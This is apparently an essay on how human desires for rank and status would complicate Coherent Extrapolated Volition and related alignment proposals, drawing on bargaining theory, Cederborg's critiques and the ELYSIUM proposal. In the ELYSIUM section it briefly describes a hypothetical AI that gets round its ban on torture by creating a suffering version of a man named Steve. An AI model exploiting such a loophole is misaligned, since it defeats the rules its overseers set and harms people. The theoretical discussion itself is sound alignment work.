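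Bob's own gain is not part of Alice's sum, even if the cure saves his life. But if Alice cares whether Bob lives, his recovery adds to her gain. People would object to a cure for a fatal disease only if they cared very little about others or a great deal about rank.

The AI could not avoid such objections by providing only goods that people do not compete over. People care less about rank in health than in many other things, but better health also helps them run faster, look better and keep their jobs longer.

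### Deals that fail over status

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing and the law does not obstruct it, people will make every deal that benefits them all. Grolleau, Marciano and Mzoughi (2018), in *How status seeking may prevent Coasean bargaining*, argue that some of these deals will fail because one party would lose status. They repeat Plutarch's story that Julius Caesar said he would rather be the first man in a wretched Alpine village than the second in Rome.

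In the model, A cares only about money, while B's satisfaction is half his money plus half his lead over A. Each of the model's three possible deals would make both people richer than they are at the start.

| | A's money | B's money | B's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Deal 1 | 15 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Deal 2 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Deal 3 | 30 | 25 | 10 |

B would refuse deals 2 and 3, although either would give him 5 more. Deal 1 would keep his lead in money at 10 and, by Grolleau and colleagues' own figures, leave him more satisfied, yet they think he would resist it too because it narrows his lead. B has reason to object only when A gains more than twice as much as he does.

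A could also pay B to agree. If A handed over 4 of the 30 in deal 3, A would have 26 and B 29. B's satisfaction would then be 16, more than he started with. Grolleau and colleagues doubt that such payments would always work. B may not feel his status has recovered when the money comes from someone he considers beneath him, and A may have to keep paying for years. They also mention profitable business alliances that failed because the two chief executives could not agree on who would get the top job.

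In the model, one person's concern for status can block a deal between two people. An AI acting for all of humanity would have to deal with billions of people, some of whom might refuse any payment.

### Twenty cakes and a fanatic

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg discusses a proposal to protect people under the parliamentary model by letting their delegates vote only on Pareto improvements. This would prevent fanatics from having the AI torture anyone, since torture makes its victims worse off. Cederborg replies that in a large population, anything a powerful AI did would make somebody worse off, as would doing nothing, so the delegates would have no options to vote on.

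A commenter answered with an example. Nine heretics and one fanatic have one cake each, and a button can produce twenty more. The heretics want cake and do not want to be tortured. The fanatic wants cake too, but also wants the heretics to suffer, and he minds every cake they receive as much as he enjoys one of his own. If he gets eleven of the new cakes and each heretic gets one, he gains eleven points from his cakes and loses nine because of theirs, so all ten people are better off. The commenter admitted that this split was not especially fair, but he expected Pareto improvements to exist whenever the gains from an agreement were larger than people's wish to hold one another back.

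The same bribe could work on one person who hated to see others catch up, but it would fail if all ten people were like the fanatic. Each new cake would then please one person and annoy nine, so twenty cakes would add 20 points of pleasure and 180 of annoyance. No matter how the AI shared them out, somebody would be worse off.

Cederborg replied with the example of a fanatic whom no amount of cake could win over. The fanatic believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics and that any AI which neglects this duty is unethical. He would rather have no such AI than let an unethical one decide the world's fate. If even one heretic refuses to be punished, no option is a Pareto improvement. Even an idle AI makes the fanatic worse off, because he compares it with a world in which nobody built one.

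The commenter accepted this, and suggested comparing the AI's actions with what would happen if it existed but did nothing. Cederborg then imagined a second fanatic, who thinks that something that never acts is not a person, and so objects to the AI only once it does something. The commenter found this example less convincing. He also expected an AI with septillions of stars to find many Pareto improvements, as long as nobody had pathological wishes, such as wanting others to get the opposite of what they want. But he cited a survey in which over 16% of people said they would go to hell themselves if it made certain others suffer, and he agreed that such wishes make it very likely that no Pareto improvement exists. Cederborg answered that the number of options makes no difference if one person demands exactly what another refuses.

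Someone could raise a similar objection based on rank. If Dennis cannot bear anything being more powerful than he is, he becomes worse off when the builders switch on a superintelligence, whatever it does. He might accept one that obeyed him, but almost everyone else would reject it.

CEV as Yudkowsky described it does not give every person a veto. The proposal Cederborg was criticising does, and his argument against it is strong, because a population of billions probably contains at least one person who would object to any given action.

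### How large a group could block a cure?

In another of Cederborg's examples, one person's objection does not stop an AI that follows the wishes of a group. Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants him to stop liking it, everyone feels equally strongly, and nobody has any views about personal freedom. Cederborg concludes that any AI that does what the group wants will change Dave.

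Yudkowsky once believed that nobody should affect anyone else without consent, even slightly. By 2004 he was no longer sure, because he thought that ruling out all such effects would destroy much of human nature. His rules for coherence allow the AI to act despite some people's objections if the agreement in favour is strong enough.

He gives no formula for how many objectors it would take to stop the AI. For a sense of scale, suppose the AI multiplies the number of people on each side by how strongly they feel. The table shows how many times as strongly each objector would have to feel as each supporter for the two sides to balance.

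| Share who object | If objections count the same as support | If objections count three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | ⅓ |
| 10% | 9 | 3 |
| 1% | 99 | 33 |
| One person in eight billion | About 8 billion | About 2.7 billion |

The supporters of curing a fatal disease include people who will otherwise die. If a hundredth of humanity objected to losing a few places in rank, their objection could hardly be 33 times as strong as everyone else's desire for the cure. Many people who want high rank would not object at all, because the cure would not lower their rank or would be worth more to them than the places they lost.

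There could be far more objectors if a cure helped a few people and slightly lowered the rank of many. Suppose a town has 100 runners, and the ten with asthma always come last. The AI cures them, and they end up spread evenly through the field. The ten rise by an average of 45 places, and the other ninety drop by an average of 5. If all the runners cared only about their place, and valued every place equally, the total gain and the total loss would both be 450 places. Giving any extra weight to objections would then make the loss count for more than the gain.

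Only very unusual runners would produce this result. Normally, the ten would also be glad to breathe properly, and most of the ninety would want a cure to exist in case they or their children needed it. But the example shows that rank desires could block a useful action, even without any fanatics, if enough people held them and cared about little else.

Even then, the AI would not have to shut down. Yudkowsky would have it suspend itself when people's volitions are too unpredictable or self-contradictory to work with, and the runners' wishes are neither. The AI would leave the asthma untreated and still do whatever people agreed on, such as feeding anyone who was starving. Feeding a starving runner might help them overtake someone, but few people would want to keep the runner hungry for that reason.

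### Raising everyone in the same order

The AI could also cure the ten runners and make the other ninety fast enough to stay ahead of them. Everyone would run faster and keep their place, and the ten would breathe more easily. A runner who cared only about rank would be no worse off, and anyone who also cared about health or speed could be better off. Rank desires of this kind therefore cannot block every action, even under a rule that allows only Pareto improvements.

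Evidence suggests that people accept changes more easily when they preserve the existing order. In *Rank reversal aversion inhibits redistribution across societies*, Xie, Ho and colleagues asked people in several cultures whether to accept transfers of money. Adults were twice as likely to reject a transfer if it reversed the order of incomes. The aversion was exceptionally strong among nomadic Tibetan herders, who have little contact with markets, and it appeared in children between ages six and seven. A person may dislike reversals simply because they value stability, without wanting to be on top. Still, the results suggest that when an action changes some people's rank, the objectors may include others whose own rank would not change.

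Preserving the order is not enough for someone who cares how far ahead they are. Suppose Alice has 20 and Bob has 10. If the AI gives each of them 10 more, Alice keeps her lead of 10 but no longer has twice as much as Bob. If it doubles what they have, she still has twice as much, but her lead grows to 20, which Bob may resent. The AI would have to know whether each of them cared about the difference or the ratio.

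No gift can satisfy them both if Alice cares only about increasing her lead and Bob cares only about reducing it. More generally, suppose Alice loses *v* points for every point Bob gains, and Bob loses *w* points for every point Alice gains. The AI can make both of them better off by giving them more only if:

*v* × *w* < 1

If *v* is 3 and *w* is ¼, the AI could give 3½ points' worth of goods to Alice and 1 to Bob. Alice would come out ½ a point ahead and Bob ⅛. So gifts can still help both people when one is very jealous, as long as the other is only mildly jealous. If *v* and *w* are both 2, no gift can help them both, but taking 1 point's worth from each would. Each would lose 1 point and get 2 points of satisfaction from the other's loss. An AI that made every Pareto improvement it could find would therefore make both poorer.

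Even where preserving the order works, it keeps people in their current ranks, whether or not those ranks are fair. If Bob stays in second place, he is no worse off than he is today, but he may be worse off than he would have been without the AI, since he might have overtaken Alice next year. Births are also a problem, because any child who doesn't join the order at the bottom and stay there will push somebody down.

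### Who benefits when "no" is easier than "yes"?

Yudkowsky makes it easier to block an action than to win support for it, which favours people who are already ahead. Alice can stay first if the AI does nothing about Bob's asthma, whereas Bob needs the AI to act. Objections get extra weight regardless of the reasons for them, so an objection to losing first place gets the same advantage as an objection to being hurt.

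In discussing whether anyone should check the AI's plans in advance, Yudkowsky asks, "should the past have a veto over the future?" He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that federal law had ended slavery, and most abolitionists would recoil from marriages between black and white people. Abolition also took away slaveholders' rank. CEV would be based on their extrapolated volitions, not their opinions in 1800, but a slaveholder who still wanted to be above others after extrapolation would have had a reason to object.

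Other parts of the same rules limit this advantage. Bob's wish to breathe is clear, steady and easy to explain, so it keeps its full weight. It can also count as a "no", because he wants the AI to prevent an asthma attack.

Yudkowsky also requires less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than a wide one. Bob could overtake Alice in a vast number of otherwise different futures, so she would need a lot of support to rule them all out. Preserving the whole order would be even harder to justify. Ten runners can finish in 3,628,800 different orders, so an AI that kept them in one order forever would be steering them into a very narrow future, and the runners who wanted that would need nearly everyone else to agree.

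## Could a compromise give everyone part of what they want?

Runners who would never agree on a permanent order might still agree on how to share out first place. For the two people who wanted different juices, Arbital recommends finding one that both like or, failing that, tossing a coin.

Suppose Alice and Bob both want the town's running title. Unless both would be happy to share it, a coin toss is harsher here than it was with juice, because the loser ends up with the outcome they wanted to avoid, not just a drink they can put up with.

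### Coin tosses and turns

A coin toss gives Alice and Bob equal chances of the whole prize, but one of them ends up with nothing. Taking turns gives each of them the prize half the time, though how much that is worth to each depends on what they want.

| What the person wants | Coin toss for permanent first place | First place every other year |
|---|---|---|
| To have been first at least once | 50 | 100 |
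| To spend as many years in first place as possible | 50 | 50 |
| To be first and stay first | 50 | 0 |

Someone who wants lasting superiority gets nothing from taking turns, because they are certain to lose the title. They would prefer the coin toss, although it gives them nothing half the time. If only one of the rivals is like this, a better deal is possible. Bob might only want to have been first once, while Alice wants a title that nobody will ever take from her. Bob could hold the title for a year, and Alice could have it from then on.

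Taking turns and holding a lottery both give each person less as the number of rivals grows. If eight billion people took equal turns at being first in the world over a century, each turn would last about 0.4 seconds. Over a billion years, each person would get about 46 days. A lottery for permanent first place would disappoint all but one of them.

For people who want as many years as possible, the table gives half the years the same score as an even chance of all of them. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, the philosophers Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) describe a donor, James, who is unsure whether poverty or animal welfare matters more and feels drawn to splitting his money between them. They doubt that people like James would generally be just as happy to toss a coin and send everything to one cause. If Alice and Bob likewise prefer sharing the title to tossing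 a coin for it, half the years are worth more than 50 points to them, and they should take turns.

### Paying for first place

If Alice and Bob also want other things, one of them could give the other some of those things in exchange for first place. Suppose Alice would give up 10 units of other goods to be first, Bob would give up 4, and second place is worth nothing to either. A coin toss is then worth 5 units to Alice and 2 to Bob on average. If Alice instead takes first place and gives Bob 3.5 units, the deal is worth 6.5 to her and 3.5 to him, so each is 1.5 units better off than with the coin toss.

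Any payment between 2 and 5 would leave both of them better off, so they still have to agree on a figure. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that gives the highest product of the two people's gains. Each gain is the difference between what the person gets from the agreement and what they would get without one, which is their negotiation baseline. If Alice pays *p*, the product is:

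(10 − *p* − 5) × (*p* − 2) = (5 − *p*) × (*p* − 2)

Payments of 3 and 4 each give a product of 2. A payment of 3.5 gives the highest product, 2.25.

Nash's method avoids having to compare how strongly different people feel. If Alice felt everything five times as strongly, every product would be five times as large, and 3.5 would still be the best payment. The AI only needs to know how each person would trade rank against other goods. But the method can favour people who care little about other goods. A duke with more land than he can use might give up 10 estates to be first, while a clerk who wants first place just as much could not give up any.

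The result also depends heavily on the baseline. Alice ends up first in every row of the next table, because she would give up more of other goods for first place than anyone else would, but her payment varies from nothing to 7.

| If they don't agree | Payment to Bob | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is first | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| They toss a coin | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Bob is first | 7 | 3 | 7 |

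If the baseline is the present order, whoever is already ahead can keep first place for nothing or sell it.

### When neither wants anything else

If Alice and Bob care only about rank, Alice can't persuade Bob to give up first place by offering him a house or a longer life, because neither is worth anything to him. They can bargain only over each person's chance of winning. Raising Alice's chance from 50% to 60% lowers Bob's to 40%, so no change from an even coin toss can help them both.

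The same thing happens if the baseline is last place for each of them. If Alice's chance of first place is *q*, her gain is 10*q* and Bob's is 4(1 − *q*). The product is 40*q*(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* is ½. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove a general version of this result. When two parties have opposite preferences between two options, and each party's baseline is its worse option, Nash's method gives each party a chance of winning equal to its share of the influence. With equal influence, the result is the same as Arbital's coin toss, even though Alice's figure is 10 and Bob's is 4.

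A third option can change this. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, each party values its favourite option at 1, the other party's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. Nash's method selects the compromise if neither side has more than about 70% of the influence. Alice and Bob should therefore share first place if sharing is worth 0.7 to each of them, but toss the coin if it is worth only 0.3.

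People who care only about rank can also trade if they care about different kinds of rank. Suppose Alice values being chess champion at 9 and being mayor at 1, while Bob values them the other way round. Tossing a coin for each title would give them an average of 5 each. If Alice becomes champion and Bob becomes mayor, they get 9 each.

An AI that settled each contest separately would miss this trade. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the same difficulty in the case of Jenny, who is torn between two moral theories. She has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on homeless people or on preventing human extinction. If she takes the decisions separately, she should toss a coin for each under Nash's method. If she takes them together, she can follow each theory on the decision that matters more according to that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider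 it a fault that the method's results depend on how people divide up their decisions. This would matter less for a superintelligence that could consider every contest at once, but even it couldn't arrange a swap between two people who cared only about being mayor.

### A parliament of eight billion

The parliamentary model is a way to bargain over all issues at once. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, gives each moral theory delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates make deals and then vote. If someone gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism, the egoist delegates will mostly get their way. But they might agree to donate part of the person's income to preventing human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates care so much about it.

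A plain majority vote would give the egoists no reason to make that concession. Bostrom therefore has the delegates bargain in the belief that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, explain that even a small party then has something to bargain with, since the other delegates want to keep its favourite option out of the supposed lottery.

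If the delegates in the CEV version make no deals, each votes for whatever their own person would like best. The delegates therefore expect one randomly chosen person to get their way entirely. This is the random-dictator baseline, and any deal has to be better than that for the people who make it. Newberry and Ord point out that their system differs from choosing a dictator, because delegates may have agreed on compromises before they vote.

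Most people who want power would have good reason to accept a deal in which nobody rules. Suppose Dennis thinks that living under another ruler is 1 point worse than having no ruler. His chance of becoming dictator is one in eight billion, and otherwise somebody else will almost certainly rule him. He should therefore accept the deal unless ruling the world would be worth at least about eight billion points to him. If he doesn't mind being ruled and cares only about becoming ruler, he has no reason to give up his chance without getting something in return.

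### More harm, more bargaining power

Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in using this baseline for CEV. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he imagines a tiny group of fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment an AI could devise. The fanatics would accept a lesser punishment if it were much more likely to happen. The heretics' delegates believe that even a few votes for the worst punishment create some risk of it, so they agree to vote for the lesser one. That risk doesn't exist, because the fanatics' first choice would never get the most votes. The lesser punishment could still be horrific, as long as the AI could think of something far worse.

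In his 2023 note on Arbital rejecting the random-dictator baseline, Yudkowsky put figures on the danger. He imagined that 1% of people would like to create Hell for everyone else, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. Count Heaven as 1 and a future containing nothing as 0. If the other 99% all want the same Heaven, the baseline is worth this much to each of them on average:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

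This is slightly worse than nothing, so the 99% would do better to hand over the whole future in return for a promise not to create Hell. Yudkowsky added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

The fanatics in this example would create Hell even if nobody offered them anything to stop, so they aren't bluffing. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg explains that their power depends on how much harm they want to do. Someone who wants to inflict a minor harm can demand only a minor concession.

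People who want high rank usually don't want to create Hell, so they could have much less bargaining power. The table keeps Yudkowsky's 1% but varies what that group would do if it were in charge. The last column shows how much of their own Heaven the other 99% would give up to prevent it.

| What the 1% would do | Value to everyone else | Most the others would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone a good life, but rank above them | 0.9 | 0.1% |
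| Take everything | 0 | 1% |
| Do as much harm as Heaven does good | −1 | 2% |
| Create Yudkowsky's Hell | −100 | Everything |

Someone who wants to be above others and treats them well would therefore have less bargaining power than someone who wants to take everything. People who hardly care about rank might also be happy to let the 1% have their titles, since they would lose very little.

But the 0.9 is an assumption about how other people feel, and it doesn't depend on the motives of the 1%. Alice might wish nobody harm and want only a permanent order with herself at the top. If Bob would find life at the bottom of that order worse than no life at all, its value to him is below zero. His delegate would then give up a great deal to avoid it, so Alice gets her bargaining power from how much Bob would hate the result.

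Some desires for rank would also lead people to do harm they didn't want for its own sake. If Dennis wanted to be as many times richer than everyone else as possible, both becoming richer and making other people poorer would help. As dictator, he would do both and leave everyone else with almost nothing. Cederborg's objection would therefore apply to him, though less strongly than to the fanatics.

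A commenter on Cederborg's post thought the problem was unlikely to matter in practice, because true fanatics are rare and people who advocate eternal torture might change their minds on reflection. The commenter also thought that minds designed for happiness could probably feel about as much happiness as suffering, as in the third row of the table. The reply was that the people most determined to hurt others would still get the largest bonus, whatever group the AI consulted. The commenter's points would make the bonus smaller, but it would still reward people for wanting to hurt others.

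The other baselines have faults too. If the delegates knew that the most popular option would win, any united majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else. If the baseline were an AI that did nothing, Alice could demand something in return for a lead she already had. Cederborg's own rule, which usually lets people stop the AI from counting other people's wishes about them, would remove the fanatics' bargaining power and most of Alice's.

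### Trading with people who want something else

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill are more hopeful about bargaining between people with different values. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they imagine that most people want a utopia much like the good life as we know it, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the minority could have every other galaxy within reach. Each side would get a future almost as good as it could wish for. Superintelligent negotiators could find many such deals and write unbreakable contracts.

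These trades are possible because the two sides want different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with similar values may have less to offer each other. Two people who both care most about worship, but follow different gods, can't perform an act of worship that serves both. Either could more easily trade with someone who cares mostly about the environment. Rivals for first place have the same problem as the two worshippers. But if a utilitarian had no interest in titles, Alice could support their plans for distant galaxies in return for a high position at home.

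Such bargains may not become easy even as everyone gets richer because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, some selfish desires never run out. Someone might want to own galaxies as collector's items, or to have more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival. Still, they see some force in the argument that people will satisfy their own needs and then spend most of what is left on helping others.

Abundance could also make it harder to pay people for giving up rank. Suppose everyone became so rich that another unit of goods meant only a hundredth as much to them. Alice would then pay up to 1,000 units for first place and Bob up to 400. Under Nash's method, she would have to pay him 350 instead of 3.5. If she had only 100 to spare, she couldn't buy first place outright, but she could pay Bob to accept a coin toss weighted in her favour. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly argue that people who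 bargain now might be content with goods they will soon have plenty of, but that those goods will no longer satisfy them once they are very rich.

Rivals who can't agree on who should win can sometimes agree to compete using fewer resources. If two people each planned to fill 1,000 galaxies with art to outdo the other, they could both cut their plans to a tenth. Their ranking would stay the same, and 1,800 galaxies would be free for other uses. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, studies a broader class of changes to how parties bargain, which make everyone better off whatever strategies they started with. These changes can make conflict less destructive without giving either side more bargaining power. For example, if Alice had a 60% chance of beating Bob in a ruinous contest, they could instead hold a lottery with the same odds.

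Moorhouse and MacAskill's greatest worry about trade is threats. In one of their examples, a man cares deeply about animals, and a woman who doesn't care about them threatens to mistreat them unless he gives her resources. If she carries out the threat, he may lose more than he could have gained from all his other deals. Someone who wanted first place could likewise threaten to spoil whatever a rival cared about most. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, and they say they haven't studied the problem in depth.

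### A world for each person

Dividing up the galaxies could go further, until each person had a world of their own. In *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko (2024) recommends separate utopias based on each person's extrapolated volition. A few rules would apply everywhere, including bans on unwanted torture and on using one's utopia as a weapon. People who wanted different things could then live as they liked without having to agree.

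Roko expects desires for rank to survive this arrangement, and thinks most people would fill their world with other people and put themselves at the top of its hierarchy. That would satisfy Alice if she only wanted to rank above somebody, but not if she wanted to rank above Bob, who would be living in a world of his own. It also wouldn't satisfy her if she wanted to be first among everyone, because eight billion people would each be first in a different world.

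Roko also suggests a "cosmic block" to keep people in one utopia from knowing about the others. Alice might then believe that nobody anywhere ranked above her. But if she wanted this to be true, and not just to believe it, she still wouldn't have what she wanted, like Fred holding an empty box that he thinks contains a diamond.

The AI could build Alice a copy of Bob who was willing to rank below her. This might not satisfy her if she cared about the original Bob, and he might object too. In a comment on the proposal, Cederborg imagines an AI that serves one person and wants to punish another, named Steve. The rules forbid it to torture anyone or create people against their will, so it designs a version of Steve who believes he has a duty to be created and who suffers because of the way his mind works. If Steve regards this person as himself, the AI has hurt him without breaking the rules.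 An AI serving Alice could humiliate Bob in the same way. Roko replied that the AI shouldn't know that Steve exists, but accepted that it might still do some harm to the new people it created.

Those new people would fill the lower places in the hierarchies. If they also wanted to be first, each would need a world with more people below them, and so on without end. The AI could avoid this by creating people who didn't mind where they ranked. Roko regards joining a hierarchy that someone else heads as a kind of harm, even with consent, but doesn't think this means the AI should never create such people. A ban would prevent some people from existing who would have enjoyed their lives. Alice might still be dissatisfied if she wanted to outrank people who wished they were in her place.

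To settle disputes between utopias, Roko suggested letting anyone stop an activity in another world by giving up as many resources as the activity uses. The AI would then destroy both sets of resources. Roko expected this loss to encourage people to negotiate. Cederborg replied that if 55% of people needed little for themselves, they could use this rule to destroy 90% of all resources and leave everyone else with nothing.

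Someone who cares about relative wealth might not mind the loss at all. Suppose Alice's world has 10 units of resources and Bob's has 6. If she gives up 5 to destroy 5 of his, she has 5 left and he has 1. Her lead is still 4 units, but she now has five times as much as Bob instead of less than twice as much.

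## What should the AI do when its actions change people's rank anyway?

Suppose the AI ignores rank and treats children who are ill. Alice, Bob and Carol are ten years old. Without treatment, Alice will grow to 180 cm and Bob to 175, but Carol will reach only 140 because her body makes too little growth hormone, which also weakens her bones. The AI gives her the hormone to strengthen her bones, and she grows to 185, so Alice is no longer the tallest of the three and Bob is now the shortest.

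Withholding the hormone would not have been neutral either, since it would have kept Alice ahead of a girl the AI could have cured. The AI's choices also affect how people rank in wealth and ability. If it offers free chess lessons to everyone, people who have time to practise will overtake people who don't. An AI that ignores rank is still choosing to accept whatever order its other aims produce.

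### One treatment, four policies

The AI could make each of the three children any height, so it could also choose their order. Suppose it cures Carol's bones and then follows one of four policies.

| | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 180 cm | 175 cm | 140 cm |
| Cure Carol and ignore rank | 180 | 175 | 185 |
| Keep the present order | 195 | 190 | 185 |
| Equalise | 185 | 185 | 185 |
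| Draw lots | 195, 190 or 185 | 195, 190 or 185 | 195, 190 or 185 |
| Compete under common rules | Depends on her family | Depends on his family | Depends on her family |

Keeping the present order favours Alice. Everyone gains something and nobody loses a place, as with the runners who all became faster. The 2004 rule that objections count for more than support also supports this policy, because Alice would have little to object to. But Alice was ahead of Carol only because Carol was ill. The "present order" also depends on when the AI adopts the policy. If the AI had cured Carol a few years before then, it would now be protecting Carol's lead over Alice.

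Equalising favours people who hate having anyone above them, and takes away the lead Alice would have had over Bob without any help. Equalising has some support in Yudkowsky's view that nobody, including the programmers, deserves a larger vote than anyone else. But that principle is about who decides, and people with equal votes might choose an unequal world. The AI would also have to watch every child's growth and keep correcting it, and then perhaps do the same for strength and good looks. Yudkowsky advises against managing people's lives in such detail.

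Drawing lots assigns the same three heights as keeping the present order, but does so by chance. Alice's chance of being tallest falls from certainty to one in three, while Carol's rises from zero to one in three. Bob still comes second on average, but he now risks coming last. The best argument for this policy is that it treats people with identical wishes identically. Yudkowsky takes a similar view of the random numbers that start an AI program, which he would choose by rolling thirteen six-sided dice. The cases differ because nobody knows which random number would favour them, while Alice knows how much the lottery would reduce her chance of being tallest.

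Under the last policy, the AI offers extra height to everyone on the same terms and lets families decide. Yudkowsky's preference for a few general rules supports this, as does his wish to leave humanity's undecided questions to humanity. Whom the policy favours depends on the terms. Rich families will do best if the AI charges money, families with spare time if people have to queue, and the children who care most about height if the child has to ask.

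A rule can also apply to everyone equally and still be terrible. Yudkowsky imagines a selfish majority voting to let anyone with computing power do whatever they want with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. Only the voters who care about fairness lose anything under this rule. And if the AI could predict who would win under each set of terms, it could decide the winner through its choice of terms.

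### What should the builders decide?

Yudkowsky's definition of CEV includes guidance that the AI should leave options open where humanity's future is undecided, so this guidance is part of the starting procedure. It counts against making any ranking of people permanent, whether the AI copies the present ranking or draws lots for a new one.

Waiting does not always keep options open, though. Growth hormone makes a child taller only while the bones are still growing, so if the AI put off Carol's treatment until humanity had decided about rank, it might be too late for her. The AI would keep more options open by curing Carol now and waiting to make Alice and Bob taller. This fits Yudkowsky's guess that people would want "emergency first aid". He expected them to prefer an AI that looked for a good enough outcome across the range of what they might turn out to want, rather than the best possible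 one. Nearly everyone would accept a cure for weak bones, but far fewer would see a need to make Alice 195 cm tall.

The starting procedure also includes an instruction to stop safely when volitions are too chaotic to read. Alice is only ten, so the AI might be unable to predict whether she would grow up to care about her height. It could then leave the question of rank open and ask a programmer, while still treating Carol. If humanity's volition as a whole were too chaotic, the AI would shut down and Carol would stay at 140 cm, so shutting down affects rank too. Yudkowsky recommends it because he wants a failed attempt at CEV to be visible and do no damage.

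His advice to set a few background rules concerns the society that people might choose. He means rules that work like laws of nature, such as the present one that people weaken and lose neurons as they age, which he would like to change. A new rule might be that no human body can grow taller than two metres. Families could plan around it, and the AI would not have to decide each child's dose.

Yudkowsky would leave such rules out of the starting procedure. He would perhaps leave out the coherence rules too, so the AI may not start by giving objections extra weight. The builders should therefore not write any of the four policies into the AI. The AI would instead find out which policy people would choose on reflection, and let them change it.

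He is especially wary of irreversible steps. For example, he would not begin with an AI that served each person's volition separately. Humanity could move from collective decisions to separate ones, but he saw no way to return, because no individual's volition could rewrite the whole system. A permanent ranking might be just as hard to undo if the people at the top had to agree to change it. Competition under common rules fits his guidance best of the four, mainly because people could revise the rules.

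AI models already affect people's rank, for example when Alice and Bob each ask one to improve their application for the same job. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI writes that its models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an updated "chain of command" for conflicting instructions, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

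This order of authority can settle a conflict between a user and a developer, but not one between Alice and Bob, who are both users. OpenAI also wants its models to strengthen people's ability to choose and act for themselves, and to consider the circumstances of the people affected. A model could do both by helping Alice and Bob each write a good application and leaving the choice to the employer, which is close to competition under common rules.

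### Making the contest cheaper

Competition can waste a great deal, as McAdams shows with the growth hormone. Suppose two children would otherwise be the same height. Each family would most like only its own child to take the hormone, then neither child, then both, and last only the other child. Each family does better by buying the hormone, whatever the other does. So both buy it, and the children are still the same height as each other, but both families would have been happier if neither had bought it.

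There is waste even if one family wins. Suppose Alice's family spends 10 and Bob's spends 7. Alice could have had the same lead if her family had spent 3 and Bob's had spent nothing, so 14 of the 17 is wasted. If the winner spends *x* and the loser spends *y*, the waste is:

(*x* + *y*) − (*x* − *y*) = 2*y*

McAdams compares limits on this kind of spending to an arms control treaty, which saves two enemies the cost of matching each other's weapons. A government could limit what people spend to compete, or guarantee them a minimum of the things they give up to do so. He expects people to give up safety and leisure especially, because their neighbours can see a new car but not a safer workplace. His most extreme example is *karoshi*, the Japanese word for death from overwork, which he attributes to competition for rank among colleagues. In a poll he cites, more than 40% of Japanese workers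 feared that overwork might kill them, but few planned to do anything about it. Some of them may have been more afraid of losing their jobs than of losing rank.

Rivals who want to beat one another can still agree in wanting to spend less on the contest. Yudkowsky similarly says that Israelis' hatred of Palestinians and Palestinians' hatred of Israelis pull in opposite directions, whereas the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up like the light in a laser. Rivals' wishes to spend less could add up in the same way, and the AI could act on them without favoring any of the rivals.

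The rivals might still disagree about how to reduce the resources the contest uses. Suppose a lead is worth 12 to Alice's family and a tie is worth nothing to either family.

| | Alice's family | Bob's family |
|---|---|---|
| No limit: they spend 10 and 7 | Wins and gains 2 | Loses and is out 7 |
| Each spends 7 less | Wins and gains 9 | Loses but spends nothing |
| Nobody may spend anything | Ties and gains nothing | Ties and spends nothing |

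Both families would like each to spend 7 less. Bob's family would like a complete ban even more, but Alice's would rather keep the wasteful contest than accept a ban. An AI looking for agreement could safely make the cut, because the families' order stays the same, but to impose a ban it would have to side with Bob's family against Alice's.

People rarely arrange such limits for themselves. According to McAdams, an agreement would usually have to include everyone in the comparison, because anyone who stayed out would benefit from the others' restraint. The last people to sign could also demand something extra. Offering a deal can also be embarrassing. If Jones paid his neighbours not to buy better cars than his, they would think less of him, and he would have wasted his money. Some people don't know they are competing. Two strangers who park on the same street might keep buying better cars,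 each believing they only want a "nice" one.

An institution can sometimes help people reach an agreement about status without anyone admitting its purpose. McAdams borrows an example from the economist Robert Frank, in which two miners would refuse to work in a dirty mine if they weren't afraid of falling behind each other. They could form a union and demand clean mines as a matter of humane conditions, without mentioning their rivalry. Frank also thinks that firms let workers trade pay for status, so that the most productive accept less than their work is worth because they enjoy ranking above their colleagues, while the least productive receive more than theirs is worth. An AI that could read everyone's volition could find many more such agreements without requiring anyone to admit envy.

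The AI should not try to reduce the money and effort people put into every contest for rank, because some of these contests are useful. Suppose ten people would each value a free meal for one more homeless person at $1, and the meal costs $5. The meal is worth $10 to them in total, but each person may wait for the others to pay. Someone who wants to be known as the biggest donor might pay the whole $5. McAdams suggests that the Pulitzer and Nobel prizes may work similarly, by rewarding journalists and scholars with status for work that benefits people who never pay for it. A superintelligence could provide the meals itself, but people might still do some valuable things only because they wanted to be admired for them.

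### Two governments and one tax

Taxes can also slow a contest. *Keeping up with "The Joneses"* (2022) finds that a flat tax can make people better off overall even if the government does nothing useful with the money. The tax reduces what the neighbours buy, so everyone has less to keep up with.

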